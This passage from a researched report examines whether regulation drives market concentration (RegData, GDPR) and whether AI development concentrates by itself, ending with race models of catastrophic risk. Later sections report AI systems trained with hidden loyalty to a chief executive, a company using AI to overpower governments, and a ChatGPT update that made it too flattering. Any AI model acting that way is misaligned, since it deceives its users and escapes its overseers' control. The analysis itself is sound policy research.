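Tabarrok is himself an economist at George Mason, and he and Goldschlag tried hard to find an effect. They allowed for delays of up to two years, separated general rules from those aimed at one industry, and traced regulation through suppliers and customers. They also checked whether errors in RegData could be hiding an effect, by looking at changes over as long as 14 years and by grouping industries so that errors would tend to cancel out. Few results were statistically significant, and most of those were the opposite of the effect they were looking for. For example, more regulation was associated with more job creation at firms with at least 500 employees. This doesn't help explain a loss of dynamism, but it fits Singla's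 finding that large employers gain.

### Why two studies of the same data disagree

Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), two researchers at Mercatus and a former colleague, re-ran both studies in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*. They found that the results differed because Bailey and Thomas had measured the number of new firms (in logarithms, so that changes are proportional), while Goldschlag and Tabarrok had measured new workplaces as a percentage of existing ones. They also tried different versions of RegData and broader and narrower definitions of an industry, but these did not explain the disagreement.

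For example, two industries might each have 1,000 firms, with one normally gaining 40 new firms a year and the other 100. If a rule discourages a tenth of all founders, the first gains four fewer firms and the second ten fewer. Bailey and Thomas's method treats these as the same effect, a fall of 10 per cent. In the other method, the startup rate falls by 0.4 percentage points in the first industry and by 1 point in the second, so a model that estimates a single figure for both may not detect a reliable effect.

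Chambers and colleagues then let the effect of regulation vary with each industry's startup rate in the previous year. They found a negative effect every time and concluded that regulation was associated with most of the decline in dynamism. That conclusion seems too strong, because their new measure multiplies regulation by the previous year's startup rate, and the negative effect may partly reflect that ordinary years tend to follow unusually good ones. Their replication of Bailey and Thomas was also weaker than they suggest, since the effect on new businesses was statistically significant in only two of five datasets.

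The two original studies may not disagree much. Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies that the growth of regulation from 1998 to 2011 lowered a typical startup rate of 10.6 per cent by about 0.13 percentage points. For the same growth in regulation, the margin of error in Goldschlag and Tabarrok runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.6. Their study therefore can't rule out the small effect that Bailey and Thomas found, but it is evidence against a large one. Both results make it unlikely that federal rules were the main reason Americans started fewer businesses.

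A later study using a newer version of RegData, *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022), found that 10 per cent more restrictions was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer firms of every size. Employment was also lower, by 0.6 per cent, but only among small firms, so the number of firms alone would not show that small firms were at a disadvantage.

### Europe's data protection law

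The closest digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and applies to companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. Because the law took effect on a known date, researchers could look for a sudden change instead of comparing slow trends.

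A typical website relies on a dozen or more outside companies, called vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. Within a week of the deadline, the sites had cut their use of vendors by about 15 per cent. They mostly dropped smaller vendors, and the HHI for the whole vendor market rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171.

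An HHI of 171 is still very low, but it is based on each vendor's share of connections to websites, and a site can use many vendors at once. Google's advertising platform therefore had only about 14.5 per cent of the connections in its category, even though it reached 78 per cent of sites. Some narrower markets were already highly concentrated and became more so. The index for services that measure a site's audience rose by 239 points, more than twice the increase that makes American regulators suspicious of a merger in such a market.

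Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6 per cent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. The websites were choosing suppliers, and they may have thought that a large vendor had a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble. This doesn't look like the fixed-cost mechanism, in which small firms can't afford to comply. A rule can therefore favour large companies because customers are cautious, even if small companies comply fully.

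The overall effect did not last. By the end of 2018 websites were using as many vendors as before, and the HHI was back to within 1 per cent of its old level. Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the later figures, because use of vendors had been growing before the law and might have kept growing without it, and they had no good comparison group of unaffected websites.

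*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the vendor market became more concentrated. Even websites that the law did not bind, because their audiences were outside the EU, reduced their connections to vendors.

### The missing apps

The effects on mobile apps appear much larger, but part of the evidence is in dispute. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent. The researchers found apps through Google's suggestions, which often took months to include a new app, so a simple count would have understated the number of new apps in recent quarters.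 To correct for this, they compared quarters by counting only the apps found within a fixed time after launch.

Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably did little harm. The apps that were never launched may matter more, because developers can't predict which ones will succeed. *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the NBER, which issued the paper, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could have predicted success, they would have given up mainly on apps that were going to fail. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run. This is a projection, since their data end less than a year and a half after the law took effect,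 and it leaves out any value of better privacy that users do not notice.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *Response* that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. The company had announced in 2017 that it would remove apps that were outdated or broke its privacy rules. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, and about half a million more had gone by the end of April, weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth over the following quarters. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue.

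This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't have caused. Kollnig and Binns do not address that figure. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably discouraged new apps, but launches on both stores started falling well before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the boom in apps may have been ending anyway.

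### Size, duration and design

If Singla is right, regulation caused about a third of the rise in American concentration, which makes it a major cause but leaves about two-thirds to other causes. The RegData studies suggest a much smaller effect on new businesses, but they cover a shorter period and don't measure concentration. Both sets of results can be true if regulation does more to help large firms grow than to stop new ones from starting. They give some support to the claim that rules speed up concentration, but very little to the idea that markets would stay open if governments left them alone.

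How long the effects last seems to depend on enforcement and on whether the cost recurs. The GDPR's effect on vendors had largely faded after seven months without fines, whereas the costs Singla studies recur every year and accumulate as agencies add rules. Neither case can be assumed to be typical of a new law.

The details of a rule can matter as much as its strictness. Exemptions kept small firms' costs below those of large ones for decades, and recent AI laws use size thresholds for the same purpose. The way fines are calculated may also matter. Websites with a few European visitors cut more vendors than websites with mostly European visitors, perhaps because a fine based on global revenue would have been large compared with their European earnings.

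None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a licence. Singla left out rules that control entry or prices because agencies don't estimate their costs, and RegData would count a ban on operating without official approval as a few words among thousands. The histories of airlines and drugs are still better evidence about such heavy regulation than these averages.

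## Does AI development concentrate by itself? The economics, 2022 to 2026

If regulation explains only part of the concentration in older industries, AI development might concentrate without it. The years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a partial test. The European Union's main duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Until then, almost anyone with enough money could train and sell a frontier model without special permission. American export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, are a big exception. Only a handful of companies reached the frontier in those years, but many more followed a few months behind.

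### The natural monopoly argument

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), published before ChatGPT, that AI has costs like those of a railway. Training a model is expensive, like laying track, but answering one more query costs very little, so the average cost per query falls as a company answers more of them.

The formal condition for a natural monopoly compares the total cost C when one company supplies a quantity Q with the cost when two companies divide it into Q₁ and Q₂:

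C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose customers want a trillion answers a year, and each costs half a cent to produce, or $5 billion in all. Every company must also train its own model. The total cost of serving the market is then:

| | Training costs $1 billion | Training costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| Two companies | $7 billion | $45 billion |
| Four companies | $9 billion | $85 billion |

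The condition holds in both columns because one company costs less than two. But when training costs $1 billion, four companies cost only 50% more than one, and customers might be willing to pay that for a choice of supplier. When training costs $20 billion, four companies cost more than three times as much as one. The condition can fail if a company runs short of chips or electricity, because a second company may then be able to produce the extra answers more cheaply.

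With costs like these, a price war can produce a monopoly. If two models are interchangeable, each company will cut its price until it barely covers the half-cent cost of an answer. Neither then earns back its training costs, and the one with less money gives up. Narechania thought that users' data would widen the leader's advantage, because a popular product collects more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

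Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a single model can translate, write code and tutor students, so the company that trained it can enter each new business at little extra cost. They developed the argument in a 2025 article, which Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers the most rigorous economic work of its kind.

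*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also covers the chips and cloud services that models need. ChatGPT, for example, used the GPT-4 model on Microsoft's cloud, which ran on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and all three also develop models. A cloud company can favour its own model or make customers buy its model and cloud service together. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore doubt that open-weight models can restore competition, since anyone who runs one at scale still needs the chips and the cloud. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise thinks that AI tends to concentrate power because of how it is built.

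### Why a growing market may not attract more companies

The concentration claim is that only a few companies will survive, rather than the single survivor expected under the natural monopoly argument. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why an industry may keep just a few companies however large its market becomes.

Let S be customers' total spending, F the fixed cost of competing and n the number of equal companies. In a simple model of competition, each company earns S/n² before it pays its fixed cost. New companies enter until those earnings fall to F, which gives

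n = √(S/F)

If customers spend $100 billion and the fixed cost is $4 billion, the market has room for five companies. If spending grows to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for ten, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) falls from 2,000 to 1,000. But if customers flock to the best product, winning them becomes more valuable as the market grows, so every company spends more on quality. If this raises the fixed cost to $16 billion, the $400 billion market still has room for only five companies.

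Sutton tested this on food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, concentration could be much lower in larger markets. Where companies competed through heavy advertising, concentration stayed high even in the largest countries.

AI developers compete on quality by spending on training and research, and this spending has risen very fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. These sums include the cost of answering customers' queries, so they overstate the fixed cost. But the computation used to train notable models has also grown by about 4.3 times a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

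Sutton's theory fits the frontier better than the natural monopoly argument does. For about a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no other company clearly matched it. By 2026 the frontier had moved away from monopoly, with at least three companies trading the lead. But the number of leaders had grown far less than the market had, and some well-funded contenders had dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon hired much of Adept's team. Fierce competition between the remaining companies is consistent with Sutton's theory, in which competition drives up the cost of staying in.

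### How cheap is it to follow?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make the most direct case against these arguments. They start with the size of the market, citing a guess that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train and estimating that answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion. They expect OpenAI's 2025 revenue to have exceeded $13 billion. At those costs, four companies could share a $13 billion market and still make a profit.

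However, a training run is only part of the cost of a competitive product. The developer also pays researchers, runs experiments that fail and starts work on a successor within months. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses to spending on research and growth. If a company must keep spending at that rate to stay at the frontier, that spending is part of its fixed costs, and the case for four companies is weaker than the $1 billion figure suggests.

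Their central argument is that a company can avoid most of this cost by arriving a little later. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. After t months, a model that originally cost $1 billion to train would cost

$1 billion × ½^(t/8)

That comes to about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. So this trend alone is not enough to support Goldstein and Salib's claim that it is cheap to match a frontier model six months later. In their main example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. This happened about 21 months after GPT-4's release, not a year after, as they write. The $5 million also leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, though Goldstein and Salib reply that published figures for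 OpenAI's models leave out such costs too.

They have a better argument, which is that a model's quality falls only slowly as computing power is reduced. Early research at OpenAI found that a model trained with a tenth of the computation had a prediction error only about 12 per cent higher. A follower that accepts a slightly worse model can therefore save most of the cost. Even a slightly worse model may fail at the tasks that customers pay most for, but a follower can clearly come close to matching the leader. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used about an eleventh of the computation of GPT-5, which was less than six months old. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it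 is several times too high, the saving was large.

The followers still need revenue. If several companies give away similar models, competition will push the price of using one down to the cost of running it, and none of them will recover its training costs. This is the same price war as in the natural monopoly argument, but among the followers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes their market as brutally competitive, with use concentrated on a few models. Some companies have stopped giving their best work away. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, its strongest model of April 2026, only as a service. Amazon, however, released the weights of its large Ergo model on 1 December 2026. A company may publish weights to sell its cloud services, to weaken a competitor or because its government wants it to. These motives could last for years, but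 they are less dependable than profit.

### Distillation

Followers can also learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer pays for the queries but avoids some of the much larger cost of working out how to produce such answers.

In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and trained a small Meta model on them. The project cost less than $600, and the result, Alpaca, behaved surprisingly like the OpenAI model in casual use. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such copies mostly picked up the original model's confident style and closed little of the gap in ability on tasks that the examples did not cover well.

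Later efforts were much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange had cost ten cents, the total would have been $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved the other companies' models. Skilled engineers and published research also helped those companies, so distillation probably explains only part of their success.

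In Sutton's terms, distillation lets a follower improve quality without paying the matching fixed cost, so it works against concentration. A follower can't easily take the lead this way, because it needs a better model to learn from. Leaders can also resist distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or restricting access to their strongest models. If distillation became so effective that leaders couldn't recover their spending, they might invest less or keep more of their models private.

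### User data and the rewards of innovation

Narechania expected the leader's advantage in user data to keep growing. Goldstein and Salib think a change in training has made this unlikely. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check the answers without any users. Training on data from users can also make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 because training on users' preferences had made ChatGPT too flattering.

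This is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for work where only a customer can tell whether the result was good. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data may matter again if developers train models for jobs such as an electrician's. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning directly from users' feedback may already be giving closed developers an advantage. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from user data but not Sutton's argument about spending, because problems and simulated workplaces for training also cost money to build.

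Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful, drawing on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, economists who won the Nobel Prize in 2025 for their research on growth through innovation. A company with no competitors has little reason to improve its product, but a company whose competitors copy everything immediately can't earn back the cost of improving it. A few frontier companies that profit for several months before others catch up might be close to ideal. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model at launch and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, which would be surprising if it had a secure monopoly.

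But this is a defence of having a few frontier companies, and Goldstein and Salib count roughly four. They disagree with Narechania mainly about whether those companies can overcharge their customers. They imagine an economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1 per cent as profit. These companies would have no market power in the economist's sense, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as immensely powerful.

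### How concentrated AI was in late 2026

There were three to five frontier developers, depending on how far behind a company can fall and still count. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic took the lead alone in November. Meta had come within about four points of the best model in April, which shows that a rich company can return to the frontier. xAI also trains on a very large scale. Our World in Data reports that the seven models with the largest estimated training computation all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from that list only because nobody has a good estimate for its newest models.

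There are many more developers outside this small group. Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. But that figure includes 164 models released in a single year, most of which could hardly have been among the most capable at the time.

Akimitsu also calculated or collected the index for other parts of the industry:

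| Part of the industry | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

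By these figures, models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The monopolies further up the chain don't necessarily reduce the number of model developers, since ASML and TSMC gain from having many customers. But these monopolies let a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, cut off a developer's supply.

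The figure for models is also the least reliable in the table. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose, so its customers are unusually willing to shop around. Its data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and most large business contracts. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights. Those models tend to be cheap, so their share of use is larger than their share of revenue.

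Suppose five companies each handle 20 per cent of the text, but one charges $10 per million tokens and the others charge $1. The HHI is 2,000 measured by use but about 5,300 measured by revenue, because the expensive company receives 71 per cent of the revenue. There is no comparably complete count of what customers pay each developer, so any precise HHI for paid use would be a guess, but the true figure is probably well above 1,150.

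*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures business relationships, using more than 13,000 public documents. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80 per cent of the ties between firms. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen since 2022 even though the number of companies has grown, but their evidence for the rise is mixed. They also report an increase in the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, which would mean that the HHI had fallen. The arrival of many small companies can raise the top tenth's share without giving the leaders more control.

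Computing power is concentrated by country too. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These two shares alone give an HHI of nearly 5,300. Chinese companies nevertheless built most of the leading open-weight models, so having fewer chips has not kept them far from the frontier.

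### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed, and it keeps growing by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

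The lag shows no clear trend across earlier models. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Followers have kept up through several years of enormous growth in the leaders' spending, which seriously weakens the view that rising costs will leave everyone else behind.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months, and its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train for public tests, even by accident, so private tests may better indicate ability on new tasks. Businesses also seem to find open-weight models harder to use. In Mozilla's survey, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage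 points less often than those with closed models.

Frontier companies can have little power over prices and still have a great deal of power over dangerous decisions. Competitors three to ten months behind may be close enough to keep prices down, since customers can threaten to wait. But if a new model makes it much easier to attack computer networks, a few companies decide who gets that ability for the first few months. A competitor that arrives half a year later can't stop them from releasing the model too early.

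Once an open-weight model matches closed ones, people can use the same abilities with the safeguards removed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber ability, and thinks this has roughly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI sees the gap as advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

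Models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from published security fixes that had not yet reached users.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to about eight points on its index. If progress doubled in speed and followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 16 points. The leading companies would then have more ability that nobody else could match or check.

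## Would fewer AI developers mean less catastrophic risk?

Having only a few frontier developers could reduce catastrophic risk, because they are easier to monitor and may have less reason to rush. It could also be dangerous in itself if nobody else is strong enough to stop them. Most of the formal research studies the first possibility and models AI development as a race.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

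The best-known model of this kind comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so skill matters more than cutting corners when µ is large.

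Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then wins one time in n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds d to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of d/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

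s = µ/(e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, and e is the hostility between teams. If this is at least 1, they take full precautions. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and five choose one-fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. Hostility matters as much as the number of teams. If e falls to one-half, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60 per cent risk.

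The risk also depends on what the teams know. With e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. The second row is the exception to the rule about numbers. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later qualified the finding about knowledge, showing that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if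 winning is highly decisive. Otherwise the benefit of public knowledge can outweigh the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

### Adding liability and regulation

Armstrong and colleagues left out courts and regulators. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include liability in a model of two companies that can each launch a product now or test it first and launch later. Suppose the product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an unsafe one leads to $1 billion in damages. The companies' systems are so similar that both are safe or neither is, and testing would reveal any danger. A company that launches alone keeps 80 per cent of the later market. Each company's expected profit is then:

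| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $45 million | $18 million |
| Company launches now | $62 million | $40 million |

Launching now pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies launch and each earns $40 million instead of the $45 million they would each expect if both waited. A monopolist would wait, since it would expect $90 million from waiting and $80 million from launching. The same damages therefore deter a monopolist but not two competing companies. In this example, damages above $1.44 billion would stop the race, but only if the companies could pay them.

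Raising damages to the full harm could keep a worthwhile product off the market, because a company receives only part of its product's benefit. If customers gain three times as much as the company does, the company pays a quarter of the harm under Choi and colleagues' formula. Choi and colleagues would therefore combine liability with measures that reduce the advantage of launching first, such as public support for open-weight models, and with risk-based rules like the EU's AI Act where those measures aren't enough. They also find that if testing is unreliable, each company may wait too long to launch, hoping to learn from the other's launch.

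In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how the number of developers might affect the risk. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all developers' businesses, but each developer considers only the danger it adds to its own business, and it gains customers by arriving first.

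| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| One common speed limit for all developers | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common limit reduces it to about 4 per cent. The comparison between policies is more useful than the figures. Going from three developers to two reduces the risk much less than a speed limit that binds all three. If only one of the three slows to the common pace, the risk is still 57 per cent.

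In Gan's model, requiring every developer to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the developers respond by racing faster. But the model doesn't include a regulator that can block a dangerous system, which would be stronger regulation than a research requirement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more companies makes development faster and less safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving each company more resources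 can make AGI safer, because the company can use them for both speed and precautions.

In an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This is an alternative to Stigler's explanation of why companies ask for regulation, although a company can want both that relief and protection from new competitors.

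Two companies might also slow down without government involvement. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking companies would slow down. In its model, two companies watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. They race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back if it is high, while at intermediate levels either can happen. Holding back is harder if they can hide new capabilities, because one can then build a lead before the other notices. Openness about progress therefore helps in this model, whereas it made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later.

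Having only two developers does not guarantee caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies that trust each other too little always race until disaster strikes. The company in second place may be the more dangerous one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, though this exploratory finding comes from a short, simplified game.

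### Inspection, security and shared failures

Inspection is easier when there are few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. These companies all need advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on one to three suppliers each, while each type of nuclear equipment under international control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments could require companies to accept inspection before buying large numbers of chips.

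With fewer developers, there would also be fewer places where a spy could steal a model. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Concentrating the work at a few well-guarded sites might help, though it would also give attackers a more valuable target.

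Belfield assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power, and accepts that better algorithms would weaken the plan. This has already happened to some extent, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation. Inspecting the leading companies would cover new dangers when they first appear, but not the companies that reproduce the same abilities a few months later.

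Relying on a few models also means that one fault can affect a large part of the economy. Suppose every hospital uses the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the hospitals divided themselves among three models with the same risk, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a million. In practice, developers use similar methods and data, so the failures wouldn't be independent and three companies would provide less protection than this, though still some. A competitor also has the skill and motive to expose a fault that a monopolist might hide.

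### A company or a government with no equal

The leading AI companies are now a few months apart. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of this size could become decisive once AI does most AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Other people's AI might then be too weak to defend them against the leading company's, and the police and the army would have to rely on that company for protection. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

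A company could gain such power without openly attacking anyone. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, some of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check if they did these jobs. Cotra warns that a government using systems trained to follow a chief executive's orders would in effect be run by foreign double agents.

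Whether fewer developers would mean less catastrophic risk depends on how fast AI can improve itself and whether competitors can keep up. The research organisation Forethought considers several outcomes in *AGI and World Government*. In one, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. In another, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

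Keeping several companies level would prevent any of them from dominating, but Cotra points out that a close race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers two other rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would verify compliance with both. The first rule has a serious drawback, because it would prevent a company from withholding a model that could help people make weapons. The second avoids that problem but works only if inspectors can detect a model's hidden loyalty.

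Belfield proposes a state-led alternative in which the United States, its allies and private companies jointly train frontier models at secure sites. They would begin with a pilot, gradually absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this would be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by big technology companies or a single country.

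A government that ran the only frontier AI project would be regulating itself, and it would already control the army and the police. A company would have to overpower or deceive the state to take control of it, whereas the officials running a state project would already be part of the state. Allied countries could restrain those officials if they had real power over the project, such as a veto over training runs or control of essential equipment. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Allies that only contributed money and advice would provide much less protection.

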